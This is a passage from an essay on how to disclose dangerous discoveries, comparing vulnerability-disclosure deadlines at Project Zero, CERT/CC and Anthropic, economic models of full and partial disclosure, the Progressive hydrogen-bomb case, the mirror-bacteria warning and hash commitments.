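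The duty to warn is strongest when people could protect themselves. The biologist can test this by asking what she would do with the knowledge herself. If she would store masks at home or move her parents out of a city, other people could use a warning too, and she should look for a way to recommend the same precautions without revealing the method. If she can't think of anything she would do differently, a warning probably wouldn't help others much.

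## Telling those who can fix it, with a deadline

Telling nobody about a fixable problem leaves people at risk when someone could have repaired it. Security researchers have used responsible disclosure for thousands of software flaws, and nearly all the evidence on how well it works comes from those cases.

### From the first report to publication

The right recipient is normally whoever can fix the faulty product. Google's Project Zero team looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies'. Project Zero (2019) says it reports each flaw directly to the company or open-source project responsible for the fix. It usually refuses to share reports with other affected organisations, because sharing has led to leaks and slower patches.

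Telling the maker may not be enough, because many products contain components from other suppliers. Willis (2025) uses the term "upstream patch gap" for the time when a supplier has a fix but the companies that use its component have not yet passed it on to their customers. The discoverer may want to tell those companies too, although each extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

If the maker doesn't reply, she can ask CERT/CC, the coordination centre that grew out of the 1988 response team, to contact the maker for her. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the staff may decline the case.

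The recipient also has to believe the report. The maintainers of open-source programs now receive many worthless reports written by AI models. Anthropic, an AI company, uses its Claude models to search for flaws. Its policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, says that a human researcher has generally confirmed each finding before the company reports it. Anthropic also labels the reports that began with an AI model and includes a suggested patch where it can. Providing proof is riskier for the biologist, because a convincing demonstration might teach her method to whoever sees it.

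The discoverer should state the deadline in her first message, as Project Zero does, so that it doesn't look like retaliation if she and the recipient later disagree. She can still change the date. CERT/CC tells makers that it allows some negotiation and may publish early if there is significant evidence of attacks.

The discoverer should check that the fix works before anyone releases it. Project Zero has several times received a patch that was incomplete or introduced another flaw, and has helped the maker correct it. Checking after release may be too late, because attackers can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw. Project Zero therefore regards a patch in public source code as roughly equivalent to publishing the flaw, even if nobody has labelled the patch a security fix.

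Publication then lets other people test the patch, decide how urgently to install it and look for similar flaws. If the maker says it won't fix the flaw, Project Zero publishes the details and adds its assessment of that response.

### Standards and deadlines in late 2026

ISO/IEC 29147 is the international standard for disclosing software flaws. ISO (2018) lists the second edition as current, having reviewed and confirmed it in 2024. It covers how makers should disclose flaws in their products, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers what they do between receiving a report and disclosing the flaw. Neither provides a deadline for discoverers, so most people copy one from a well-known organisation.

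The table gives the rules from CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic's policy, and Project Zero's new schedule, which Help Net Security reported in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026).

| Organisation | Time from report to publication | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, with or without a patch | Active attacks, unusually serious or trivial flaws, changes to a technical standard |
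| Project Zero | 90 days, with or without a patch; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | Active attacks, details already public, the maker asks for publication, some hardware flaws |
| Anthropic | 90 days; for reports made from 1 January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, or sooner if a patch is out | 7 days under active attack; 14 extra days if the maker is making progress |

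Project Zero announced its schedule on 13 November 2026. Until then it had followed a "90 + 30" rule, which gave makers 90 days to produce a patch and users another 30 to install it before Project Zero published the details. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that language models help attackers find flaws faster and make it more likely that several people find the same one. Attackers can also turn a patch into an attack almost at once, so the extra month gave users a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero also now finds several flaws a week in programs where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one.

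Anthropic still plans to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. This delay helps only against attackers who can't work out the flaw from the patch. Silvanovich calls the assumption that all attackers can do this immediately "reasonable, though imperfect", so a short wait may protect some users.

The wording of Anthropic's policy is harder to defend. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity complained that Anthropic had promised, in an earlier version, both to share details as soon as a patch was out and to wait 45 days after the patch. The new version repeats both promises, with a shorter wait. They are compatible only if "details" means less than "full technical details", and the policy does not explain the difference. To plan around a deadline, recipients need to know what the discoverer will publish on that day.

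### Why a deadline makes the maker hurry

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, model the deadline as a choice by a social planner, an organisation such as CERT/CC that wants to keep the total cost to society low. The planner decides how long the flaw stays confidential, and the software's maker then decides when to release a patch. A faster patch costs the maker more because it takes programmers away from other work. Users suffer most of the damage from attacks, so the maker has too little reason to hurry and typically releases the patch later than would be best for society.

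The exposure function X from the earlier comparison gives a simple version of this model. Suppose attackers learn of the flaw at a yearly rate g, and each year of exposure costs users an amount D. If the patch comes out by the deadline, the users' expected loss is

L(τ,T) = D · X(g,τ).

If the patch is late, the expected loss is

L(τ,T) = D · [X(g,T) + (τ − T)].

Here X(g,T) is the exposure during the confidential period, when attackers may or may not know of the flaw. The term τ − T is the time between publication and the patch, when they all know. Let C(τ) be the cost of having a patch ready by τ, and let λ be the share of users' losses that the maker bears, for example because customers leave. The maker chooses τ to minimise

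C(τ) + λL(τ,T),

while the cost to society is C(τ) + L(τ,T).

Before the deadline, an extra day without a patch harms users only if attackers already know of the flaw, which has probability 1 − e^(−gτ), but after publication every extra day harms them. The deadline therefore raises the maker's expected loss from delay, even though the maker bears the same share of the losses as before.

Now suppose the planner sets the deadline at τ*, the date that is best for society. At that date, waiting another day saves the maker exactly as much as the delay would cost users if the flaw were still secret, or D(1 − e^(−gτ*)) at a yearly rate. Once the flaw is public, the maker's own share of the loss is λD. If each extra day of waiting saves less than the one before, the maker will meet the deadline whenever

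λ ≥ 1 − e^(−gτ*).

So the threat achieves the social optimum if the maker's share of the losses is at least the probability that attackers would have learned of the flaw by the best date. That probability is 14% if g is 0.3, as in the original example, and the best date is at six months.

A maker that bears 20% of its users' losses would therefore patch on the day of the deadline. If the cost of a patch is inversely proportional to the time allowed for it, the same maker would take about ten months without a deadline. A maker that bears only 10% would take about 13 months, and would miss a six-month deadline by a month. In this version of the model, a shorter deadline would not make this second maker any faster. The planner should allow it seven months, because the patch would arrive on the same day and users would avoid a month of public exposure.

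Arora, Telang and Xu's own model is more general, and in it too the patch sometimes comes out exactly at the deadline. They also find that more time does not always lead to a better patch. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, such as by switching off a feature, the planner has more leverage over the maker and should set a shorter deadline. But these users' ability to protect themselves can raise the total cost, because they may leave the others worse off.

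A real discoverer doesn't know the maker's costs or its share of the losses, but she can roughly guess its share. A company whose customers can easily leave probably bears more of the losses than one whose customers are locked into long contracts.

### Do makers respond?

The direct evidence fits the model. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) found that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. That finding covers how makers react once a flaw is public, whereas a deadline is supposed to make them act before then.

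Project Zero's record is better evidence about threatening to publish. Its researchers had previously reported flaws for over a decade without deadlines, leaving the timing to makers. Many flaws took more than six months to fix, and some were never fixed. By 29 July 2025 the team had reported 2,131 flaws with a 90-day deadline, and had published only 95 of them before users could get a patch. From February 2015 it also allowed makers up to 14 extra days if a patch was nearly ready. Of the 1,927 flaws since then, makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the extra 14. Project Zero also says that one company responded 40% faster over seven years and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

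There was no comparison group, and makers may have become faster for other reasons. A company may also take more care over a report from Google than over one from a stranger. Project Zero acknowledges that some makers have put its reports ahead of others that had no deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying fixes for other flaws.

The team's most recent figures suggest that the 30-day deadline will be hard to meet. By 3 November, Project Zero's public log, *Reporting Transparency*, listed 57 closed reports from 2026. The median time to a fix was 42 days, and only 19 of the 57 took 30 days or less. Another six flaws had passed their deadline without a fix, and five of those were in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

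### If the recipient may do nothing

The original example assumed a recipient that starts work at once. Suppose instead that the recipient of a fixable finding acts with probability q and otherwise does nothing. If it acts, expected exposure is 0.036 years, as before. If it does nothing and the discoverer has set no deadline, the finding stays unfixed for all ten years and expected exposure is 6.83 years. Publishing at once leads to 0.2 years. Telling the recipient without a deadline is therefore better than publishing only if

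0.036q + 6.83(1 − q) < 0.2,

which requires q to exceed 97.6%. Few discoverers could be that sure of a stranger.

A six-month deadline limits the damage if the recipient does nothing, because the discoverer then publishes, and publicity produces a fix ten weeks later. Expected exposure in that case is 0.036 + 0.2, or 0.236 years, so telling the recipient beats publishing at once if q exceeds about 18%. Even an ignored deadline helps, because other people learn of the problem and can press whoever has to fix it.

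The same deadline does great harm if the finding is unfixable. Publishing after six months leaves 9.5 years in which every attacker knows, and total expected exposure is slightly above that. Expected exposure would have been 6.83 years if the discoverer had told the recipient without setting a deadline, and 3.68 years if she had told nobody. A discoverer who doesn't know whether her finding is fixable therefore has to weigh the risk that the recipient will neglect a solvable problem without a deadline against the risk that she will publish an unsolvable one when the deadline passes.

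The table shows how likely a fix must be for a six-month deadline to be better than no deadline, if she publishes at six months regardless of what she has learned by then. It assumes that the deadline does not make the recipient more likely to act.

| Chance that the recipient acts | A deadline reduces expected exposure if the chance that the finding is fixable exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 29% |
| 50% | 45% |
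| 90% | 80% |
| 99% | 98% |

A deadline adds less the more reliable the recipient is, so the discoverer should be more certain that a fix exists before setting a deadline for a reliable recipient. She can avoid most of the harm by promising to publish only if she still believes, when the deadline arrives, that a fix is possible. But a lazy recipient could then escape the deadline by claiming that no fix exists. She should ask for its reasons in writing and have an independent specialist check them, if the specialist can do so without learning the dangerous details.

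### More reports than people can handle

A maker may also miss a deadline because it has too much to repair. AI models have made this common. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that software security was now limited mainly by how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, rather than how fast they could find them. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

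By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws that its models had found in 680 open-source projects, and it knew of patches for 629, about 12%. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports, and many reports were recent. The company had sent 3,225 to maintainers without independent review, so some of those may be false alarms, and maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. The share of real flaws with a patch could therefore be higher than 12%, but most of the patching still had to be done.

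Reports also wait in a queue before they reach maintainers. By the same date, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real, but maintainers had received reports of only 1,862 through the firms. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, estimated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its list at its pace up to then. Until the reports go out, the people who could fix those flaws don't know about them, just as if the discoverer had told nobody.

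In the model, a threat works because the maker can pay for more speed. A volunteer with a hundred reports can usually fix one flaw sooner only by fixing another later. When Project Zero consulted makers about its new rule, some worried that harsh deadlines would push them to fix the flaws it reported before more severe ones. Project Zero won't adjust the date for severity, because attackers are no more likely to find a severe flaw than a mild one. That is a sound point about exposure, but attackers can do more damage with a severe flaw. If maintainers can't fix everything in time, they should start with the worst flaws, and Anthropic's longer deadline for milder ones gives them some room to do so.

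Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers are finding flaws much faster than before. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* quotes Anthropic as seeing more rediscovery as models improve, and as saying that models can now help write fixes too. Suppose a maker does nothing until publication. If g is 0.3, cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 prevents only about three days of expected exposure. If g is 2, meaning attackers would take six months on average to learn of the flaw, the same cut prevents about 17 days.

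But suppose the maker needs 60 days to produce the patch, regardless of the deadline. With g at 2, a 30-day deadline then leads to about 32 days of exposure, compared with nine if the discoverer had let the maker finish. The shorter deadline helps only if it speeds up the repair. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told ITPro's readers that he instead expects maintainers to "burn out and give up". Project Zero's gradual schedule gives large companies more than a year to prepare for the 30-day rule, but volunteers with no budget may not be able to use that time.

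Anthropic has already had to relax its deadline. In June, Garrity counted ten findings that were more than 90 days old and still unpublished. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reported that the company was giving maintainers 30 more days on serious flaws that had passed the 90-day limit. Recipients learn from such extensions that the deadline can change, which weakens the threat of publication. Still, publishing hundreds of serious flaws that volunteers have had no time to repair would probably do more harm.

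A discoverer with many findings can do more to get them fixed by reducing the recipient's work than by threatening to publish sooner. She can send the worst flaws first and include a tested patch with each report. Anthropic's policy says that before sending one project a large number of findings, the company tries to agree with the maintainers on a pace they can sustain.

### Why 90 days does not suit a pandemic

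A health agency might take the biologist's report seriously, have plenty of staff, and still be unable to fix the problem. When MadHatter and Byrnes discussed such a case, MadHatter started from a 90-day deadline, and Byrnes answered "Infinity". MadHatter expected agencies to take such reports seriously if they wanted to stay on good terms with the people who make them.

Byrnes has the better argument, and the deadline model gives another reason to accept it. A deadline speeds up a maker that bears too little of its users' losses, but the pandemic would endanger the agency's staff and their families too, so they already have strong reasons to hurry. Byrnes expected them to welcome help with rapid tests, wastewater monitoring and funding requests. Such help would probably speed up the work more than a threat could.

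Publication would also do less good than in software. People who read about a flaw in a program can install a patch or stop using the program, but they can't make themselves immune to a new virus. According to Project Zero, software makers that miss their deadline usually release a patch soon afterwards. A vaccine for a disease that doesn't exist yet might take years, and attackers could use the published method in the meantime.

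MadHatter's partial answer was that every dangerous process has some step that limits how fast or how often people can carry it out, and that governments can regulate that step. If the biologist's method depended on one machine that few companies sell, her finding would be fixable, because an agency could restrict sales within months and a deadline might persuade it to do so. Byrnes ruled this out by specifying that the method needed only widely available equipment. MadHatter never identified a step that a government could control in that case, and later preferred an arrangement with no deadline, in which every government knows how to do such research but MadHatter's own gets to use the knowledge first, for as long as it asks.

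The biologist can still set dates for things other than publication. She might ask the agency to acknowledge her report within two weeks and, within six months, to name the official responsible and explain what a defence would require. If it doesn't, she can go to another agency. Software researchers do something similar. Under its new policy, Anthropic aims to take a report to an outside coordinator if a maintainer hasn't responded within 15 days.

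Telling a second agency is much safer than publishing, but it still adds some risk. Suppose she tells one after six months, and it adds as much to the leak rate as the first. Expected exposure for an unfixable finding rises from 6.8 years to 7.8, compared with 9.5 if she had published then. She should accept the extra year only if the second agency can do something that the first could not or would not do.

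## Telling everyone

A discoverer can still publish if the people who could fix the problem ignore her, or if she never finds any. Supporters of full disclosure recommend publishing at once. They argue that publicity forces those responsible to act, lets people protect themselves before a fix exists, and ends the advantage of attackers who already know about the danger.

### The arguments for publishing, and the replies

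Software makers have reasons to keep quiet about flaws in their products. *Internet Security, Vulnerability Disclosure, and Software Provision* (Choi, Fershtman and Gandal, 2005) models a maker that finds a flaw after selling a program and can announce it together with a patch. Hackers then attack any customer who hasn't installed the patch. In the model, a profit-seeking maker announces flaws less readily than a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would. An outsider who publishes a flaw takes that choice away from the maker. The paper also cites a study of 114 announcements, after which software companies lost an average of 0.76% of their market value. Supporters of full disclosure hope such losses will persuade companies to test their products properly before selling them.

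Publishing a flaw puts pressure on the maker to fix it, but it also helps attackers harm the maker's customers, who did nothing wrong and may lose more than the maker does. Threatening to publish after a deadline puts much the same pressure on the maker before attackers learn anything. The need for pressure is therefore a good reason to threaten publication, and to publish if the threat fails, but a weak reason to publish on the first day.

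One argument for publishing is that it lets people protect themselves. Nizovtsev and Thursby, in *Economic Analysis of Incentives to Disclose Software Vulnerabilities*, report the view that because no two computer systems are alike, an administrator needs the complete details of a flaw, not just an announcement, to work out what to switch off or block. This is true of skilled administrators, but most people can't do much with the details, and many don't install a patch even when the maker provides one. In the exposure model, publishing a fixable finding leads to 0.2 years of exposure, while telling a reliable recipient leads to 0.036. For publication to do better, about 82% of the people at risk would have to protect themselves on the day they heard. Ransbotham and Mitra add, in the LSE Business Review, that the poorer and less sophisticated parts of society may suffer more of the harm.

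The remaining argument for telling everyone is that some attackers may already know, in which case secrecy only keeps the victims ignorant. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that at least two groups were exploiting a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, before a patch existed. Three more groups joined in after Microsoft released patches in late July 2025. The public information reached the victims, but it also more than doubled the number of known groups attacking them.

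### Is anything dangerous once everyone knows it?

MadHatter's case for broadcasting dangerous secrets depends on the claim that nothing can be very dangerous once everyone knows how it works. This is true of some things, such as a swindle, because anyone who recognises the trick can avoid it. It can also be true when defenders use the knowledge to block a step that every attacker needs, such as buying a rare machine.

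It is false when an attack is easy, the defence is slow and one attacker is enough to cause the harm. Suppose ten million people could follow a published method and one in a million of them would. That gives ten attackers on average, and if defenders stop 90% of the attempts, an average of one will succeed. That would be an excellent result against burglary, because it would prevent nine tenths of the harm. But if one success starts a pandemic, the chance that at least one attacker succeeds is still 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. Defenders would have to stop 99.9% of the attempts to reduce it to 1%.

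Software flaws often become public along with a remedy, so they provide several tests of the claim. In January 2003 the Slammer worm used a flaw that had been public for six months and that Microsoft had already patched. According to Choi and colleagues, the worm infected 90% of unprotected computers within ten minutes. *Essays in Applied and Computational Game Theory* (Canann, 2019) describes a similar failure, in which Microsoft patched a Windows flaw in March 2017 and the WannaCry attacks used it two months later to infect more than 300,000 systems in 150 countries. In 2016 somebody released the source code of Mirai, a program that took over internet-connected devices, and SecurityWeek reports that copycat versions followed.

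MadHatter could reply that not literally everyone knew, since most owners of those machines had never heard of the flaws. But publication never reaches everyone, only people who are looking for the information, and attackers have more reason to look than the owner of a networked camera does.

In the discussion with Byrnes, MadHatter fell back on arguing that only a larger and more heavily armed coalition of governments with the same knowledge can stop a bad person who has it. Even if that is right, it is an argument for telling governments, which can act on the knowledge without everybody else having it.

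### A game in which some people publish

Well-meaning people may still publish because they expect publishing to do less harm. Nizovtsev and Thursby model this as a game among W well-meaning users of a program and B attackers, all equally likely to find the same flaw by chance. A well-meaning user who finds the flaw always tells the program's maker, then chooses whether to also publish it.

If she publishes, each attacker strikes a random victim. The scale of the attacks forces the maker to release a fix, and the game ends. If each attack causes a loss of C, her expected loss is εCB/W, where ε is slightly below 1 because the attacks come after a short delay and people care less about later losses.

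If she tells only the maker, the maker does nothing, at least in the basic version of the game. Sooner or later somebody else finds the flaw. If that person is an attacker, secret attacks begin, and they multiply as more attackers find the flaw. If that person is another well-meaning user, he faces the same choice she did.

Her best choice depends on what she expects the others to do. If nobody else will ever publish, secret attacks will keep growing, and she does better to end them now. If many others will publish, secret attacks have little time to grow, and she gains by staying quiet, since the mass attack then comes a little later. In between, there is a share of publishers at which she is indifferent. Let δ be the value today of a loss of 1 that arrives one discovery later. The share is

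α = 1/[ε(1 − δ)W] − (1 − δ)(B + W)/(δW).

If the formula gives 0 or less, nobody publishes, and if it gives 1 or more, everybody does. In between, some people publish in equilibrium, even though nobody is malicious or careless.

The table applies the formula to 1,900 well-meaning users and 100 attackers. It assumes that attacks follow publication immediately and that δ is 0.99 in the middle row. The last column compares expected losses when nobody can publish with those in the equilibrium.

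| How easily people find the flaw | Share of well-meaning discoverers who publish | Losses if nobody could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Half as easily | 0.5% | 1.2 times as high |
| Baseline | 4.2% | 5 times as high |
| Twice as easily | 10.0% | 20 times as high |

In the baseline case, only about one discoverer in 24 publishes, yet the possibility of publication prevents four fifths of the losses. Nizovtsev and Thursby conclude that governments should not ban publication or prosecute people who publish.

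More people publish if there are more attackers, if the flaw is easier to find, or if users give more weight to future losses. Adding well-meaning users can raise or lower the share who publish. Nizovtsev and Thursby also say that publishing more detail, which lets attackers strike sooner, makes publication more common. But their own formula gives the opposite result, because a quicker attack raises ε, which lowers α, the share who publish.

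Fewer people publish if users can write their own fix, as they sometimes can when the program's source code is open. Fewer also publish if each attack causes a larger loss, because users then have more reason to try to write a fix.

A maker that reliably releases a fix can also make a mass attack much less likely. If the maker promises a fix by the time thirty more people have found the flaw, and each of them has a 1% chance of publishing it, the game ends in a mass attack only 26% of the time. The rest of the time the fix arrives first. Faster fixes therefore reduce losses both by shortening the secret attacks and by making publication less attractive. A discoverer who faces a responsive maker can't use the basic game to justify publishing.

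Nizovtsev and Thursby also consider discoverers who share a flaw with a closed group whose members could work on a fix. They assume that the group contains the same proportion of attackers as the public. Sharing then helps only if the members actually work on the fix, because otherwise it just informs more attackers.

The result that publication reduces losses depends on the game's assumption that each attacker hits one victim at a time. Publishing to 100 attackers therefore causes 100 attacks and no more after that. In the biologist's case, the first attack could reach everyone. The game also treats all users as alike, so whatever is best for the discoverer is best for the rest. But a skilled administrator who can protect her own network within an hour of publication may be a poor judge of what is best for a hospital.

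### The Hacker's Game

In the version of the problem Canann calls "A Hacker's Game", the software maker decides whether to reveal flaws, and users decide whether to install its updates. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* and Canann's dissertation use "disclosure" to mean releasing a patch, which shows hackers where the old version was weak. A single hacker then chooses whether to give up, pay to search for an unknown flaw, or attack users who haven't updated, which costs nothing.

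If searching costs more than the hacker can expect to gain, he gives up unless the maker reveals something. Canann proves that keeping quiet is always the better policy in this case, because a patch would give the hacker an easy attack he would otherwise lack.

Disclosure can be the better policy only if the hacker would search anyway. The simplest case is one in which searching pays while the maker stays quiet but stops paying once a patch has removed the flaw that the maker found. Let u be the share of the total possible loss that falls on users who won't update. Let a be the cost of updating for everybody else, as a fraction of the same total. If δ now stands for the chance that the hacker's search succeeds when the maker says nothing, Canann's condition for disclosure becomes

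u + a < δ.

If people who never update account for 30% of the possible loss and the burden of updating for everyone else equals another 10%, the maker should disclose only if the hacker would otherwise succeed more than 40% of the time. When searching takes so little effort that it is worthwhile even after a patch, the condition is more complicated, but it still depends on how the losses of people who don't update compare with the losses from secret attacks.

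If a discoverer publishes before a patch exists, no user can have installed it, so u is 1 and the condition can't hold. The game leaves out one exception, a flaw that users can avoid by other means, such as switching off a feature.

### What happens after publication

Field evidence on attackers is scarce because victims often don't notice or report attacks. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) avoided this problem by using honeypots, computers with no legitimate users, where hostile traffic is easy to identify. They examined traffic to 14 honeypots during nine short periods between November 2002 and December 2003 and matched it to 328 flaws chosen at random from a public database. Only 44 of the flaws attracted any attacks.

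Arora and colleagues compared changes in attacks on published flaws with changes in attacks on secret ones, and concluded that publication adds 0.74 attacks per computer per day. That figure appears to come from a mistake. Between two periods in January 2003, attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28, but the calculation counts this fall as a rise of 1.96. The attack rates they report give a corrected figure of about 0.27, nearly all of which comes from a drop in attacks on secret flaws after the first period.

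Their regression, which compares each flaw with itself as its status changes, is more informative. In it, a published flaw without a patch attracted 0.11 more attacks per computer per day than a secret one, and a patched flaw attracted another 0.17. The 0.11 difference is about as large as the standard errors, so the evidence that publication alone increases attacks is weak. Attackers took an average of 40 days to start on a flaw published without a patch and 16 days to start on one published with a patch, which also suggests that patches help attackers. Secret flaws were attacked too, and accounted for 37 of the 153 cases in which Arora and colleagues recorded attacks on a flaw during one of their periods.

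*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares security flaws that discoverers published at once with flaws they first reported privately, using 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. After immediate publication, attacks began sooner and spread to more of the firms, but they ended sooner. The total number of attacks was about the same. Mitra and Ransbotham infer from the earlier end that publication made defenders act faster, since attackers move on when a method stops working.

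The flaws weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Alerts also count all attempted attacks, not just those that do damage. Still, the result is a fair challenge to both sides of the old argument about full disclosure. The same number of attacks over a shorter period may be no worse, unless one successful attack is enough to cause the harm. Ransbotham and Mitra also warn that publication does less good when defenders are already overburdened, as many maintainers of open-source software are in 2026.

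Attackers have become much faster since these studies. Google's researchers found that the first attack came an average of 63 days after the patch was released in 2018, and one day before it in 2024. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the latest average at about seven days before the patch.

This series starts from the patch, so it doesn't measure how quickly attackers respond when somebody publishes an unpatched flaw. It also covers only flaws that attackers used, and Joos's count for early 2026 suggests that attackers are known to use little more than one flaw in a hundred. The series' figure gives a discoverer a reason to hurry if she has evidence of attacks, but without such evidence it doesn't show that attackers probably know her flaw already.

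### The hydrogen bomb article

The best-known attempt to stop a publication of this kind began in March 1979, when the American government sued *The Progressive* over an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer. Morland had pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works without access to secrets. He read encyclopaedia entries and other open literature, toured weapons plants with official permission and interviewed people who worked on the bomb.

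The government argued that the Atomic Energy Act covered the design even if a private person had worked it out from public sources. Judge Robert Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He ordered the magazine not to publish, reasoning that wrongly banning the article would infringe freedom of the press, while wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear annihilation.

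The ban lasted about six months. During the case, a researcher found detailed weapons reports on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the government's weapons laboratory. Officials had released them by mistake. Then Charles Hansen, a programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, gave his own account of the design in a letter to a senator. A newspaper in Wisconsin printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped its case the next day. *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. Because the case ended early, no higher court decided whether the ban was constitutional.

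No government is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of the article. That is weak evidence that it did no harm, because the judge feared it might save a country time, and weapons programmes are too secret for outsiders to tell whether it did. North Korea, which claimed a hydrogen bomb test in 2017, had decades to learn the design from other sources or work it out alone.

When the government sued to stop the article, it told every reader that Morland was roughly right and gave other amateurs a reason to try the same thing. The secret was already weak, since one determined outsider could reconstruct it from public material. The remaining protection was the cost of building the weapon, which publication did little to reduce. This case should reassure a discoverer only if a similar barrier would remain after she published. The biologist's method has no such barrier, because it needs only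 common equipment.

### When to publish at once

The strongest reason for immediate publication is that attacks are already under way and the victims can do something about them. In the exposure model, a fix comes 0.5 years after a confidential report but 0.2 years after publication. If attackers are certain to know the finding already, reporting it confidentially means 0.3 more years of attacks. But publication also brings in new attackers. It reduces the total damage only if those who already know would do more than 40% of the yearly damage that all attackers would do after publication. A criminal group that is breaking into thousands of computers may do that much, but a spy who uses the flaw on a few officials probably does not. If the maker is likely to respond quickly, giving it a few days before publication would be better still.

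Publication may also be right if there is no one to report the flaw to. The maker may have gone out of business, and the coordinators may have declined the case. Makers had never released a patch for 77 of the 328 flaws in the honeypot study. People who depend on an unpatched program can protect themselves only by changing how they use it or by giving it up, and they won't do either unless somebody tells them why. Before publishing, the discoverer should check that users have an alternative. The owner of a faulty document reader can install another one the same day, while a hospital may need years to replace a scanner.

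If someone has already published the details where attackers will find them, publishing them again adds little danger and may bring them to defenders' attention for the first time. A discoverer may also want to publish so that no authority can keep the knowledge to itself, but that depends on how much she distrusts the authority.

None of these conditions holds for the biologist while nobody is using her method and a health agency is willing to listen. An outbreak would give her reason to publish some of what she knows. Byrnes pointed out that once a virus is spreading uncontrollably, it hardly matters who knows how to make it. A method for making new viruses, to which nobody is immune, would still be dangerous. If her method could do that, she should immediately publish whatever helps doctors recognise and treat the disease, but still keep the method to herself.

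## Telling part of it

A discoverer can tell only part of what she knows, for example by publishing the signs of a new disease but not the method for causing it. Partial disclosure is meant to help defenders plan without giving attackers what they need to act.

How well this works depends on how long attackers take to work out the missing part. Suppose that a public warning leads to a fix as quickly as full publication does, in 0.2 years. The exposure model then gives these results:

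| Average time attackers need after the warning | Exposure if fixable | Exposure if unfixable |
|---|---|---|
| None (full publication) | 73 days | 10 years |
| 2 months | 30 days | 9.8 years |
| 6 months | 13 days | 9.5 years |
| 5 years | 1.4 days | 5.7 years |

Telling a reliable recipient about a fixable finding also led to 13 days of exposure. A public warning therefore does better only if attackers would need more than about six months to work out the missing details. If the finding is unfixable, silence is still the best choice, at 3.7 years, because even a vague warning prompts some people to look for it.

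### A general warning

The simplest form of partial disclosure is to describe a danger without explaining how to bring it about. In December 2024, 38 scientists did this for mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. Many molecules in living things could come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed molecules and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both.

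Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024) that immune systems might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium and that the natural predators of bacteria might be unable to consume it. They could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They also thought no treatment could reach enough of the natural world to stop the spread. The J. Craig Venter Institute said in a press release, *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024), that scientists had begun early work towards making one, though success was at least a decade away.

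The group included researchers who had long hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most of its members began as sceptics. Their agreement is better evidence than the same conclusion from people who had expected danger from the start.

Their accompanying technical report admits that publication would draw attention to a potentially destructive development, and gives two reasons for accepting this. First, the people most likely to create a mirror bacterium were well-meaning scientists, who would carry on unless somebody warned them. A confidential report could not have reached them all, since some had probably not yet chosen their careers. Second, making a mirror bacterium within ten years would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, so a malicious reader could do little with the warning, and funders and governments had time to keep the task difficult.

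Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody fund or permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that nobody make certain essential components, such as a complete mirror genome. They also suggested monitoring purchases of some materials. Governments could therefore control several steps in the making of mirror bacteria, unlike with the biologist's pandemic.

The warning from Adamala and colleagues is still a gamble, because nobody can withdraw it if the work becomes cheap. It was a reasonable gamble, since well-meaning researchers would otherwise have made the work cheaper without knowing why they should stop. Adamala and colleagues also had no recipe to hide, whereas the biologist has one that anyone who guessed it from her warning could use with common equipment.

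### Hash commitments

A discoverer may want to prove later that she had a finding by a certain date. Szilard's plan for delayed printing would have dated secret papers by sending them to journals, where editors would have seen them. With a hash commitment, she publishes a short code computed from her paper, which lets her prove the date later without showing the paper to anyone in the meantime.

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to find a second file with the same string. The discoverer publishes the string now and the file later. Anyone can then hash the file and check that the strings match, which shows that she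 had the file when she published the string and has not changed it since.

Anthropic uses this method for the software flaws that its models find. On 2 November 2026 its public ledger had 7,349 entries, each with a hash of one finding's details. Before Anthropic tells the maintainers of the affected program, an entry shows only the hash and a date. Once the maintainers have the report, the entry also shows how severe the flaw is and when Anthropic found it. The name of the program and the type of flaw appear only when the disclosure period ends.

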